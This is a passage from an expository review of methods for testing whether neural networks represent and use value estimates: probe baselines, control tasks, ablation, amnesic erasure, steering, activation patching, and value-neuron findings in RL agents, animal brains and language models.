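Value depends on the situation, so a network that represents its situation accurately carries the information needed to work out the value, even if it never does so. Suppose an agent walks straight along a corridor of ten squares towards a pellet worth 1 at one end. With γ = 0.9, the value is 1 at the pellet, 0.9 one step away, 0.81 two steps away, and so on down to 0.39 at the other end. A straight line fitted to the agent's position predicts these values with an R² of 0.98, so a value probe would do that well on a network that represented only its position.

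The control is to predict the same label from the true state, using the same kind of model, and check whether the activations predict it better. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) did this in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Each network's task was to bring a simulated system to rest. The system, a simple mathematical model of a rhythmically firing nerve cell, has two variables. The network received only a noisy reading of one of them, the voltage, so it had to track the other in memory to act well. Leeftink and colleagues wanted to know whether the memory held only an estimate of the two variables or also information about value.

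They decoded the gradient of value rather than value itself. The gradient measures how much the best achievable future cost would change if each variable changed slightly. In control problems of this kind, the best action depends on the gradient. They computed the correct gradients numerically along 500 optimal trajectories, fitted a linear map from the networks' memory to those gradients on 80% of the trajectories, and tested it on the rest. They compared six types of recurrent network, training ten copies of each.

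For five of the six types, the networks trained on reward alone reached an average R² between 0.86 and 0.91. On its own, this is weak evidence that they represent the gradient of value, because a linear map from the true state to the gradient already reached 0.870 on the optimal trajectories. Leeftink and colleagues recalculated this ceiling for the states each trained network visited. Only one type, S6, clearly exceeded it, by 0.049. Four others were within about 0.02 of it, and the remaining type fell 0.14 short. When the researchers added a training term that pushed the memory to predict the critic's gradient, five of the six types clearly exceeded the ceiling. So these networks could represent more about value than a linear map could recover from the state, but training on reward alone mostly did not produce such representations.

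The result comes from one small system and concerns gradients of value, not value itself. Adding 5 to the value of every situation leaves all the gradients unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks represented how much reward or cost to expect overall. Whether a probe predicts gradients or values also affects how hard a linear baseline is to beat. If an agent's cost is x², where x is its signed distance from a target, then the gradient is 2x and a linear map from x predicts it perfectly. The cost itself has no linear relation to x when the agent visits both sides equally, so a network could beat a linear baseline for cost just by representing x². A fair baseline for a value probe should therefore include squares and products of the state variables, or a small nonlinear model of them.

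Failing to beat the ceiling doesn't prove that a network has no value estimate either. In the corridor, a network that computed the value exactly could add at most 0.02 to the R² that position gives. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing environments in which the same state can have different values, for instance by moving the pellet between episodes or changing its reward.

### What the policy already implies about value

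Even when a probe reads more than the state, it may be reading the policy. Consider an agent that wants reward but also gets a bonus for keeping its choices random. In a given situation it picks the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a)

The first sum is the expected reward. The second, with its minus sign, is the *entropy* of the policy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and the *temperature* τ sets how much the agent cares about it. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum occurs where Q(a) − τ log π(a) is the same for every action. Call this shared quantity V(s). Rearranging gives

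log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ

and since the probabilities add up to 1, V(s) must equal τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ). Researchers call such a policy *soft-optimal*. Xu and colleagues use this identity to explain why a capable language model might carry information about value at all, while noting that it holds only in an idealised case.

The identity also implies that action probabilities alone do not determine V. Suppose τ = 1 and two actions have values of 3 and 2. Then V = log(e³ + e²) = 3.313, and the log probabilities are −0.313 and −1.313, which correspond to probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. If the actions are instead worth 1 and 0, V falls to 1.313, but the probabilities do not change.

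| Action values | V(s) | Probabilities | Difference in action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 3.313 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.313 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 1 |

Anyone who knows the probabilities and τ can calculate the difference between the action values, and also how far each lies below V(s). Nobody can calculate V(s) from them. Only the level of value, which differs between the two rows, goes beyond the policy. (This V includes the bonus for randomness. The expected reward alone is 2.731 in the first case and 0.731 in the second.)

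A probe for differences in action value is therefore poor evidence against habit strengths. At the fork, a network that turns left 80% of the time has a log-probability difference of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The true difference in action value is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and dividing it by τ = 0.22 gives roughly the same number. Even if the 80% came entirely from repetition, a probe could recover the 0.3 from the activations that produce the choice. A probe is more informative when it disagrees with the network's choice. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports language models in which a probe ranks the better action first while the model picks the worse one. A probe that only read off the model's preference could not do that.

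Neuroscientists ran into this problem before anyone probed artificial networks for value. They had identified "action-value neurons" in the striatum by fitting the cached-value rule to an animal's choices, which gives an estimated value for each of two actions on every trial, and then looking for neurons whose firing correlated with exactly one of the two values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated a learner that has no action values and instead adjusts its choice probability directly by REINFORCE. Its simulated neurons fire in proportion to that probability, yet the standard analysis classified 38% of them as action-value neurons, compared with about 9.5% expected by chance. These neurons were related to both estimated values, with opposite signs, but their firing was noisy, so often only one relationship reached statistical significance.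 Including choice in the analysis, a common precaution, lowered the figure only to 36%.

They proposed testing whether a neuron's activity is related to the overall level of value. For two actions, the sum Q₁ + Q₂ measures this level, while the policy depends on the difference Q₁ − Q₂. The sum and difference are uncorrelated when Q₁ and Q₂ vary equally, because their covariance is Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂). In a simulated experiment designed this way, 47% of true action-value neurons were related to the sum, compared with 6% of policy neurons, close to the 5% expected by chance. A neuron that represents only overall value would also pass, so identifying an action value requires a relation to both the sum and the difference. In the simulation, 32% of the action-value neurons and 5% of the policy neurons met both conditions.

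For an artificial network, the researcher can build the test into the environment. One set of forks offers pellets worth 3 and 2, another offers 1 and 0, and the probe has to distinguish the two sets at forks where the policy's action probabilities match. The probabilities need to be matched because trained agents aren't exactly soft-optimal and may choose more decisively where more is at stake. A less strict alternative is to give a baseline model the log probabilities of all the actions and measure how much adding the activations improves its predictions.

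Success on this test would be evidence that the network contains more than habit strengths. It would not show that the network's choices depend on its estimate of expected reward, because layers shared by an actor and a critic have to represent the level of value for the critic even if the actor doesn't use it. Finding out whether the choices depend on the estimate requires changing the activations to see whether the choices change.

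### Slow drift

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's other objection is that two unrelated quantities will often seem related if both change slowly, because each makes only a few independent changes over a session. In the experiments they criticised, reward probabilities stay fixed for a block of trials and then change, so the animal's estimated values rise and fall slowly. Neurons' firing rates also drift slowly, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the task. Standard significance tests treat every trial as independent, so they overstate the evidence that firing rates and values are related.

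Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk and paired them with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The standard analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, the same percentage as among simulated neurons that did represent action values. They then paired real recordings with the simulated values. The analysis classified 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons, along with 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats and 43% of neurons from the basal ganglia of rats learning a different task. Studies of the striatum had reported between 10% and 40%. Longer experiments do not help, because the correlation needed for significance falls as trials accumulate, while chance correlations between slowly changing signals remain.

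Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's solution was to compare how strongly each neuron's activity relates to the action values from its own session and to those from other sessions. A neuron counts as representing action value only if the relation to its own session is unusually strong. This test reduced detections among the random-walk neurons to chance level and still detected 29% of the true action-value neurons. When they reanalysed the basal ganglia recordings with the values from the rats' actual sessions, the standard method identified 32% of neurons as representing action values and the new one identified 3.6%.

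Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalyzing their own recordings from eight brain areas in 27 rats. They used the session-swapping test and three others. One generates artificial sessions from a model of the animal's learning, and two scramble the neural signal while preserving its slow fluctuations. On simulated neurons with no value signal, all four gave false positives at about the expected 5%. On the real neurons, the other three tests found more action-value neurons than chance predicts in every area but one. The session-swapping test found fewer, though still more than chance predicts in several areas, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that this test is too strict for their experiment. The better side always switched at the start of a new block, and blocks had similar lengths, so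 the values in one session often resembled those in another.

They also addressed the policy objection. In all the rat areas, signals for the sum of the action values were stronger overall than signals for their difference. Pure policy neurons would not produce this pattern. Many neurons carried both signals. The evidence for value signals in the brain is therefore better than the 2018 critique implied, though the original percentages were probably inflated.

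The only area without a significant action-value signal was the dorsolateral striatum, where Daw and colleagues had located the cached-value system. This is consistent with what Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue, that the regions supporting habit don't carry cached values. But the result comes from 123 neurons in rats that were still adjusting to changing rewards, when one would not expect habits to dominate.

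Controls of this kind are now common in neuroscience. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* tests significance against artificial sessions. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* corrects each decoder's R² by subtracting the average R² that the same decoder reaches on a null distribution built for that session.

Many activations in a frozen artificial network change steadily over an episode, as value does, even though the network has no drifting electrodes and does not get tired. In the corridor, an agent that always starts at the far end gets one step closer to the pellet with every move, so a unit that only counted steps would predict value with an R² of 0.98, as position does. Thousands of steps from a few dozen episodes may amount to only a few dozen independent observations, so the researcher should compute significance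 from episodes, not steps.

Swapping labels between episodes works as a control here too, with the limitation that Shin and colleagues identified. If every episode is the same walk down a corridor, one episode's labels fit another's activations perfectly, and the control would reject even a network that computes value. Episodes therefore need to differ in length, starting point and size of reward. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where hidden states from early in a chain of reasoning lead to success more often than later ones. One of its controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position in the chain. A probe that had learned only position would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, but all 50 main probes did better on the real ones.

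### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is itself a trained model, and a powerful enough one can compute a quantity that the network never did. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this problem in ELMo, a language network. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

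| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the random tags show that the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting probes at the time, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

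For a value probe, the equivalent check is to give each situation a random value, keep it fixed across episodes, and train the same probe on these values. Linear probes need this check too. A linear map from 500 activations can match any set of labels on up to 500 situations, as long as no situation's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. A small maze may have only 100 squares, so the probe can memorise the value of every square. Testing it on new episodes won't reveal this, because they cross the same squares. The researcher has to hold out whole regions of the maze, or whole mazes.

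*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) shuffles all the labels at random for one of its control probes. This can expose a leak between training and test data, but it can't show how much of a good score comes from memorisation. Fully shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new data, so even a probe with a huge capacity for memorising will do badly on the test set.

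Low selectivity has more than one explanation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that replaces the probe with a learned prompt scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although a different test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe could have supplied the random tags. Such tags are easy to learn from a network that clearly represents each word's identity, just as random values will be easy to learn from a network that clearly represents its position in a maze. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, still recommends control tasks, but treats low selectivity as a sign that the result is unclear rather than as proof that the property is missing.

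Baselines computed from the input address the question more directly. The researcher trains the same probe on the network's input, such as screen pixels, and on the activations of an untrained network with the same design. If either predicts value nearly as well as the trained network's activations do, training has added little that the probe can detect. Simple summaries are also worth trying. Choi and colleagues found that the length of the model's response was much less predictive than the hidden states.

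Devaluation gives an especially clean version of this baseline. If the fork looks the same before and after the pellet loses its value, the current view cannot explain a change in the probe's output there.

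## Testing whether a policy uses the value it carries

A layer shared by an actor and a critic may hold an estimate of expected reward that only the critic uses. In a second network, the same estimate might determine every choice. The activations in that layer could be identical in both networks, so no probe of it could tell the networks apart. The networks differ in their later weights, and a researcher can detect the difference by changing the activations and running the rest of each network.

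The useful measurement is usually the change in log-odds between two actions. An agent that turns left 99.9% of the time may shift its preference a good deal before it turns right in a test, and counting its turns would miss this.

### Ablation

In an ablation, the researcher replaces the output of a unit or a larger component with something uninformative, such as zero, the average over many runs, or the output from a run picked at random. If the agent relied on the component to value the pellet, its preference at the fork should change. But any damage can change behaviour, so the researcher should also ablate equally many random units with similar activity. Another control is to test the agent on a task that doesn't depend on expected reward, such as walking round a wall. If the agent bumps into walls after the ablation, the ablation also impaired something other than value.

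Zero can be a poor replacement for a unit's activity. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all replacements on one scale, where +1 is the unit's normal activity, −1 is its activity on a matched input of the opposite kind, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a unit's activity is 5 when the pellet is good and 3 when it is worthless, so the midpoint is 4. At the good fork, setting the unit to zero is a dose of −4, which puts it four times as far from the midpoint as the worthless pellet would. Setting it to 4 would remove the contrast between the two pellets instead of exaggerating it.

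Other components can also make up for part of what an ablation removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knocked out one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between words, another attention layer's effect on the answer grew. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several models, although it was noisy and incomplete.

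Ahmad and colleagues attribute the compensation to components that already oppose the ablated one in the intact network. They asked four language models to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. They then varied these neurons' signal in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons. The contributions of 68 directions changed steadily with the signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction to it. Lines fitted to three signal levels also predicted the contributions at levels in between, which suggests that the opposition is always present rather than switching on after damage. The team had selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so such opposition may be less common elsewhere.

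Suppose a value unit adds 1 to the log-odds of turning left, and a later unit subtracts 0.4 times whatever the first one adds. Ablating the value unit then lowers the log-odds by 0.6, which is the unit's total effect but less than its direct contribution of 1. If the network holds a second copy of the value, ablating one copy may have no effect even though the choice depends on value. The researcher would have to ablate both copies to detect that dependence.

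### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

Value may be spread over many units. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a way to delete a property without knowing which units carry it. They train a linear probe and remove the directions it reads. For a single readout direction w, this means replacing the activations h with

h − [(w · h)/(w · w)] w

Researchers train a linear probe on the network's activations and remove the directions it uses. They then train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common answer. They then run the rest of the network on the erased activations.

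Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before erasure. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Erased property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
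| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information from BERT did not hurt its performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from erasure. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions at random did almost as much damage as erasing them.

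A further control checks whether the erasure removed more than the intended property. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct label for the erased property and retrained the final step. Accuracy returned to 97.3% for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information that BERT needed.

The method removes only information that a linear probe can read, and later layers can sometimes reconstruct it. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. A researcher who erases value therefore needs to probe for it again in later layers.

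Erasing value from a game-playing agent may also erase information about anything that varies with value. In the corridor from the previous section, position predicts value with an R² of 0.98, so the procedure would also delete nearly all linear information about position. If the agent then lost its way, the cause might be the missing position information, even if the agent had never used value. Restoring the true value would not settle the question, because it would also restore the information about position. As with probes, the remedy is to move the pellet or change its worth between episodes.

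### Steering and the readout direction

In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activations and measures how the log-odds change as the vector grows. The controls are random vectors of the same length, readout directions from probes trained on shuffled values, and behaviour that shouldn't depend on value. Random vectors can be a weak control because much of a random vector may lie in directions that don't affect later layers. A stronger control is a direction that encodes another property, such as wall colour, and along which activations vary as much in normal runs as they do along the value direction.

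A value probe's readout direction can be the wrong vector to add to the activations, though it seems the natural choice. Suppose a layer has only two activations, (v + n, n), where v is value and n is unrelated noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second from the first and recovers v exactly. When v rises by 1 in a normal run, the activations move by (1, 0). But the smallest edit that raises the decoded value by 1 follows the readout direction and moves them by (0.5, −0.5). That edit's effect on the policy depends on what the policy reads from the layer.

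| What the policy reads | Effect of a natural rise of 1 in v | Effect of adding (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First number minus second | +1 | +1 |
| Sum of the two numbers | +1 | 0 |
| Second number only | 0 | −0.5 |

Steering along the readout direction can give the wrong answer about whether a policy uses value. It would suggest that a policy that reads the sum doesn't respond to value, when in fact it does. The same edit changes the behaviour of a policy that reads only the second number, even though that policy ignores value.

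Erasure also has trouble with this layer. Removing the direction (1, −1) leaves the sum, v + 2n, which still correlates with v, so the next probe removes the sum too and leaves nothing for any policy to read. Removing two random directions would have the same result, so the control could not reveal the problem.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use almost the same example for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, with a heartbeat as the noise in both sensors. They call the decoding weights a *filter*, because the weights must cancel noise as well as pick up the signal, and they call the direction in which the signal appears in the data its *pattern*. In another of their examples, one sensor distinguishes two conditions and the other has no information about them, yet the best classifier gives the uninformative sensor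 twice the weight because it helps cancel noise.

Haufe and colleagues also show how to calculate the pattern from the filter. For one probe with output v̂, the pattern is

a = Cov(h, v̂)/Var(v̂)

Each activation has its own covariance with v̂. In the two-number layer, v̂ equals v, and its covariance is Var(v) with the first number and 0 with the second. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), the direction in which the activations naturally vary with value.

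A pattern still reflects correlation, so it includes anything that tends to change with value. If the good pellets were usually on the left, the pattern would partly encode "left". It is safer to compare pairs of runs that differ only in what the pellet is worth, and to steer along the average difference between their activations. This still moves the activations in a straight line, whereas natural activations may follow a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that fits the curve and steers along it.

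### Patching from one run into another

In *activation patching*, the researcher replaces a component's activations with those from another run, so there is no need to choose a direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher puts a component's activations from that run into a run on a similar prompt about the Colosseum. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

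To test whether the policy uses value, the researcher can run two forks that differ only in the pellet's worth, copy one layer's activations from the run with the worthless pellet into the run with the good one, and measure how far the log-odds move towards those of the worthless-pellet run. A suitable control copies activations from a run where the pellet is equally good but something else differs. Copying a whole layer transfers everything that differs between the runs, so a change in choice shows that something linked to the pellet's worth matters, but not that it is an estimate of reward.

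To be more specific, the researcher can copy only the part of the activations along a chosen direction. With a direction u of length 1, the patched activations are

h_B + (u · h_A − u · h_B) u

where h_A comes from the first run and h_B from the second. This brings back the readout problem. In the two-number layer, a patch along the probe's direction between runs whose values differ by 1 produces the misleading edit (0.5, −0.5), while a patch of the whole layer produces the natural change (1, 0).

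### Edits that open an unused pathway

An edit can also produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network whose three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second is always 0 unless it is edited, which would change the output.

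Suppose a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run where x is 5 into a run where x is 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third unit, which normally carries x to the output, hasn't changed. The output changed because the difference in the first unit between the two runs led the patch to activate the second unit. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the patch found where the network stores x.

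Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in the language model GPT-2 Small. In one example, the model had to name Mary after a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone. To do this, it tracks where the repeated name first appeared. The researchers used *distributed alignment search*, which looks for the direction along which patching best produces a desired change in the output. In one layer, patching along this direction reduced the log-odds of the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer slightly increased them. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

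Makelov and colleagues also searched the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Patching along the best direction there reduced the log-odds by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. Patching the whole stream reduced them by 123.6%, and patching along the direction with its unreadable part removed still reduced them by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues take this direction to be genuine. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching along even this direction has a larger effect than patching the whole stream, so an optimised patch may exaggerate the direction's importance.

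Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They argue that a real representation will often have a part that doesn't affect later layers, so removing that part is an unreliable test. In the three-unit network, even the third unit would fail the test, because a patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8 after the removal. Wu and colleagues expected that rescaling the remaining direction to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, would strengthen their case. But with the standard patching formula, the rescaled direction gives an output of 5, as does the misleading direction (1, 1, 0), because only one direction in this network affects its single output. The three-unit network therefore can't show whether the test works.

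Wu and colleagues' other objection is that the suspect patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues consider the shift in log-odds more informative, because several components contribute to the task and one alone may not be enough to change the answer.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods of editing activations produce activations unlike those in normal runs. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, modified four language models by planting pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts. They then used distributed alignment search to find directions that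 control whether the model writes "he" or "she". For the three kinds of pathway that drive individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful edits worked mainly through the planted pathway.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.2% of successful whole-layer patches and average-difference edits depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. The risk therefore seems greatest when an optimiser chooses the edit for its effect on behaviour. Keeping edits close to natural activations is not enough to avoid this risk, because in the pronoun task the edits that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. In a study of value, it is safer to take the edit from matched runs than to search for the direction that changes choices most.

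### Probing and editing a hidden state

*When Does Reward Teach State?* uses probes and edits on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each agent's task contains an *automaton*, a set of states with a fixed rule for how each symbol changes the state. In one task, the symbols are 0 and 1, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent earns a reward if the number is even at the end. The agent chooses about half the symbols, and the environment picks the others at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, so it must keep track of the state. The experimenter knows the rule and can calculate the true state at each step and the highest achievable success rate.

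Probes fitted to the agents' own runs somewhat overstated how well the agents represented the state. With these probes, agents failed to reach the threshold for representing the state in 106 of 153 randomly generated automata. When the probes used random play instead, with the networks frozen, the number rose to 112, as ten more automata failed and four no longer did. In a separate task, where agents had to track the remainder of a binary number divided by 5, the recovery score fell from 0.48 to 0.26.

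The study then edited some agents' activations along the decoded state direction and checked whether the preferred action changed to the one the automaton's rule predicts. In seven agents that were also trained to predict the state, the action changed as predicted in 32% to 68% of cases. Random edits of the same size produced the predicted change in 0% to 21% of cases.

Agents trained on reward alone were less consistent. In a task that rewards sequences ending in 101, probes could read the state well, but the agents earned much less than the best possible reward. Across five agents trained from different random starts, edits to the state produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. Three agents clearly responded to the state edits, and the other two responded no more than they did to random edits.

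Those two agents may have ignored the state, or the edit may have missed the direction through which the state affected their actions. According to the study, when an agent performs poorly even though the state is readable, that does not by itself show that the agent isn't using the state. A successful edit to the state also does not show that an agent acts on value, because the agent can go directly from "odd" to "choose 1" without estimating any reward.

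### What a null result needs

If a researcher edits the value at the fork and the agent keeps turning left, the policy may not use value, or the researcher may have edited the wrong kind of value. An agent that acts entirely on value chooses by comparing action values, so raising the values of both turns equally wouldn't change its choice. Raising the state value V(s) alone wouldn't change it either. To test whether the policy uses value, the edit has to change the value of one action relative to the other.

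The researcher also needs to know how large an effect to expect. In the previous section, an agent with action values of 0.9 and 0.6 turned left 80% of the time, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.22. If that agent acts on value, lowering the value of turning left to 0 should reduce its left turns to about 6%. A null result is convincing if the confidence interval rules out a shift near that size, which a small experiment may be unable to do.

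The researcher also needs to check that the edit worked as intended. Probes on later layers should show the new value, since the network may have restored the old one. The researcher can also patch the activations of the whole layer between the good and worthless forks. If this changes the choice but the value edit doesn't, the layer carries something about the pellet's worth that the edit missed. If neither changes the choice, the information may be taking another route through the network, and the researcher needs to patch other layers or several at once.

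A positive control shows whether the procedure can detect the use of value. The researcher could train a network of the same design to choose by comparing action values, then apply the same edit. Liu and Chen's experiments show why this matters. Their test for neurons outside the normal range caught 80% to 94% of the edits that succeeded only because of planted pathways of the kinds it was designed to detect, but at most 2.6% when the planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range. The nearly clean results from the unmodified models were therefore much less reassuring than they would have seemed without this comparison.

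Finally, the researcher has to test several trained networks, because even thousands of edits to one network don't show how others turned out. A researcher who tested only one agent from the 101 task, and happened to pick one of the two unresponsive ones, could easily have concluded that this kind of training produces agents that ignore the state.

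## Signals of expected success in language models

A language model is a policy too. Its situation is the text so far, and its actions are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Developers often train it further with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With this reward and no discounting, the state value of a half-written solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. In 2026, four teams reported signals inside language models that resemble state values. The signals rise when an attempt is going well, but "going well" can mean several things, which have different implications for explaining habit.

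### Success, confidence and worth

The *chance of success* is the probability that the model's attempt will earn the reward. *Confidence in the current course* is the model's tendency to continue what it is doing instead of checking it or trying something else. The *learned worth* of an option is the reward the model has learned to predict from choosing that option over another.

These quantities are often correlated, but not always. Suppose a model can solve an equation by two methods, each correct 95% of the time. Its chance of success is high, but neither method is worth more than the other. If the model then makes an error in the third line, its chance of success might fall to 10% while it continues as confidently as before.

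The cached-value account explains persistence by a stored value that still favours the old option. To play this role, a signal must differ between the options, exist before the choice and influence it. It must also be learned from past reward and stay high when the outcome loses its value.

The chance of success in the whole situation cannot by itself be used to compare options, because it is the same whichever option the agent is considering. A model could compare them by imagining taking each one and estimating the chance of success afterwards, but that would be planning. Confidence in the current course fits any of the habit accounts. A model might carry on without checking because a cached value is high, because it has often done the same thing before, or because it is partway through a stored sequence.

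### A few coordinates that predict success

Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a value probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly. To find out how many of the numbers the probe needs, they ranked its inputs by the total size of the weights leading from them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, fewer than 1% of the hidden state's coordinates predicted success about as well as all of them. They call these coordinates *value neurons*, and found similarly small sets in other models and in tests of science, coding and following instructions.

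Predictions made before the model began its answer were only moderately accurate. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a question the model goes on to answer correctly gets a higher prediction than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two benchmarks, the value neurons averaged 0.67, compared with 0.52 for the models' stated confidence and 0.62 for predictions based on question length. In the smallest model, question length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. The 0.67 average may be too high because it uses the best pruning level in each case. For predictions made at the end of a completed answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 on a further set of mathematics problems.

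Xu and colleagues tested whether a model needs these coordinates by setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The model, Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, normally solves 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

| Coordinates set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
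| Random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

After the ablation in layer 5, the model got almost 99% of the problems wrong, which is more damage than losing an estimate of success should cause. A model that lost only this estimate should become worse at evaluating its own solutions. It might abandon good ones or keep bad ones, but it shouldn't fail on nearly every problem. The ablated coordinates probably carry something else that the model needs for mathematics.

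Xu and colleagues also measured factual recall to test how specific the damage was. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on primary-school mathematics and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. This rules out complete breakdown, at least for layer 2. But factual answers are short and worked solutions are long, so a small disturbance at every token would hurt the solutions far more. If the ablation spoiled one token in a hundred, a five-token answer would contain no spoiled tokens 95% of the time, and a 100-token solution only 37%. A fairer comparison would use tasks that need equally long answers but no reasoning.

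Xu and colleagues warn that value neurons may overlap with coordinates whose activations are unusually large. Zeroing such a coordinate changes the hidden state far more than zeroing a typical one, so random coordinates are too weak a control. Results for Wanda, which takes activation size into account but uses no reward probe, confirmed this concern. Zeroing the coordinates it selected in layer 3 cut accuracy by 27 points. Xu and colleagues also tested four known kinds of outlier in layer 2, which lowered accuracy to 65.8% at worst, so known outliers don't explain the whole effect. They add that probes trained on different runs may select different coordinates. They call the intervention results preliminary and credit an independent replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of them.

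The success-related signals in value neurons seem to exist before reward-based training. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with two models that other developers had made from it by reinforcement learning. Their overlap measure implies that each trained model shared about 45% of its top 1% of coordinates with the base model, where chance would give 1%. However, coordinates whose large activations stay in place through training could produce the same overlap.

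### Signals of unexpected progress

Xu and colleagues also looked for signals that resemble the reward prediction error from the learning rule for cached values. They split each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish it several times from the end of every paragraph, which gave an estimated chance of success V̂ at each point. The error for paragraph t is

δ = γV̂(after paragraph t) − V̂(before paragraph t)

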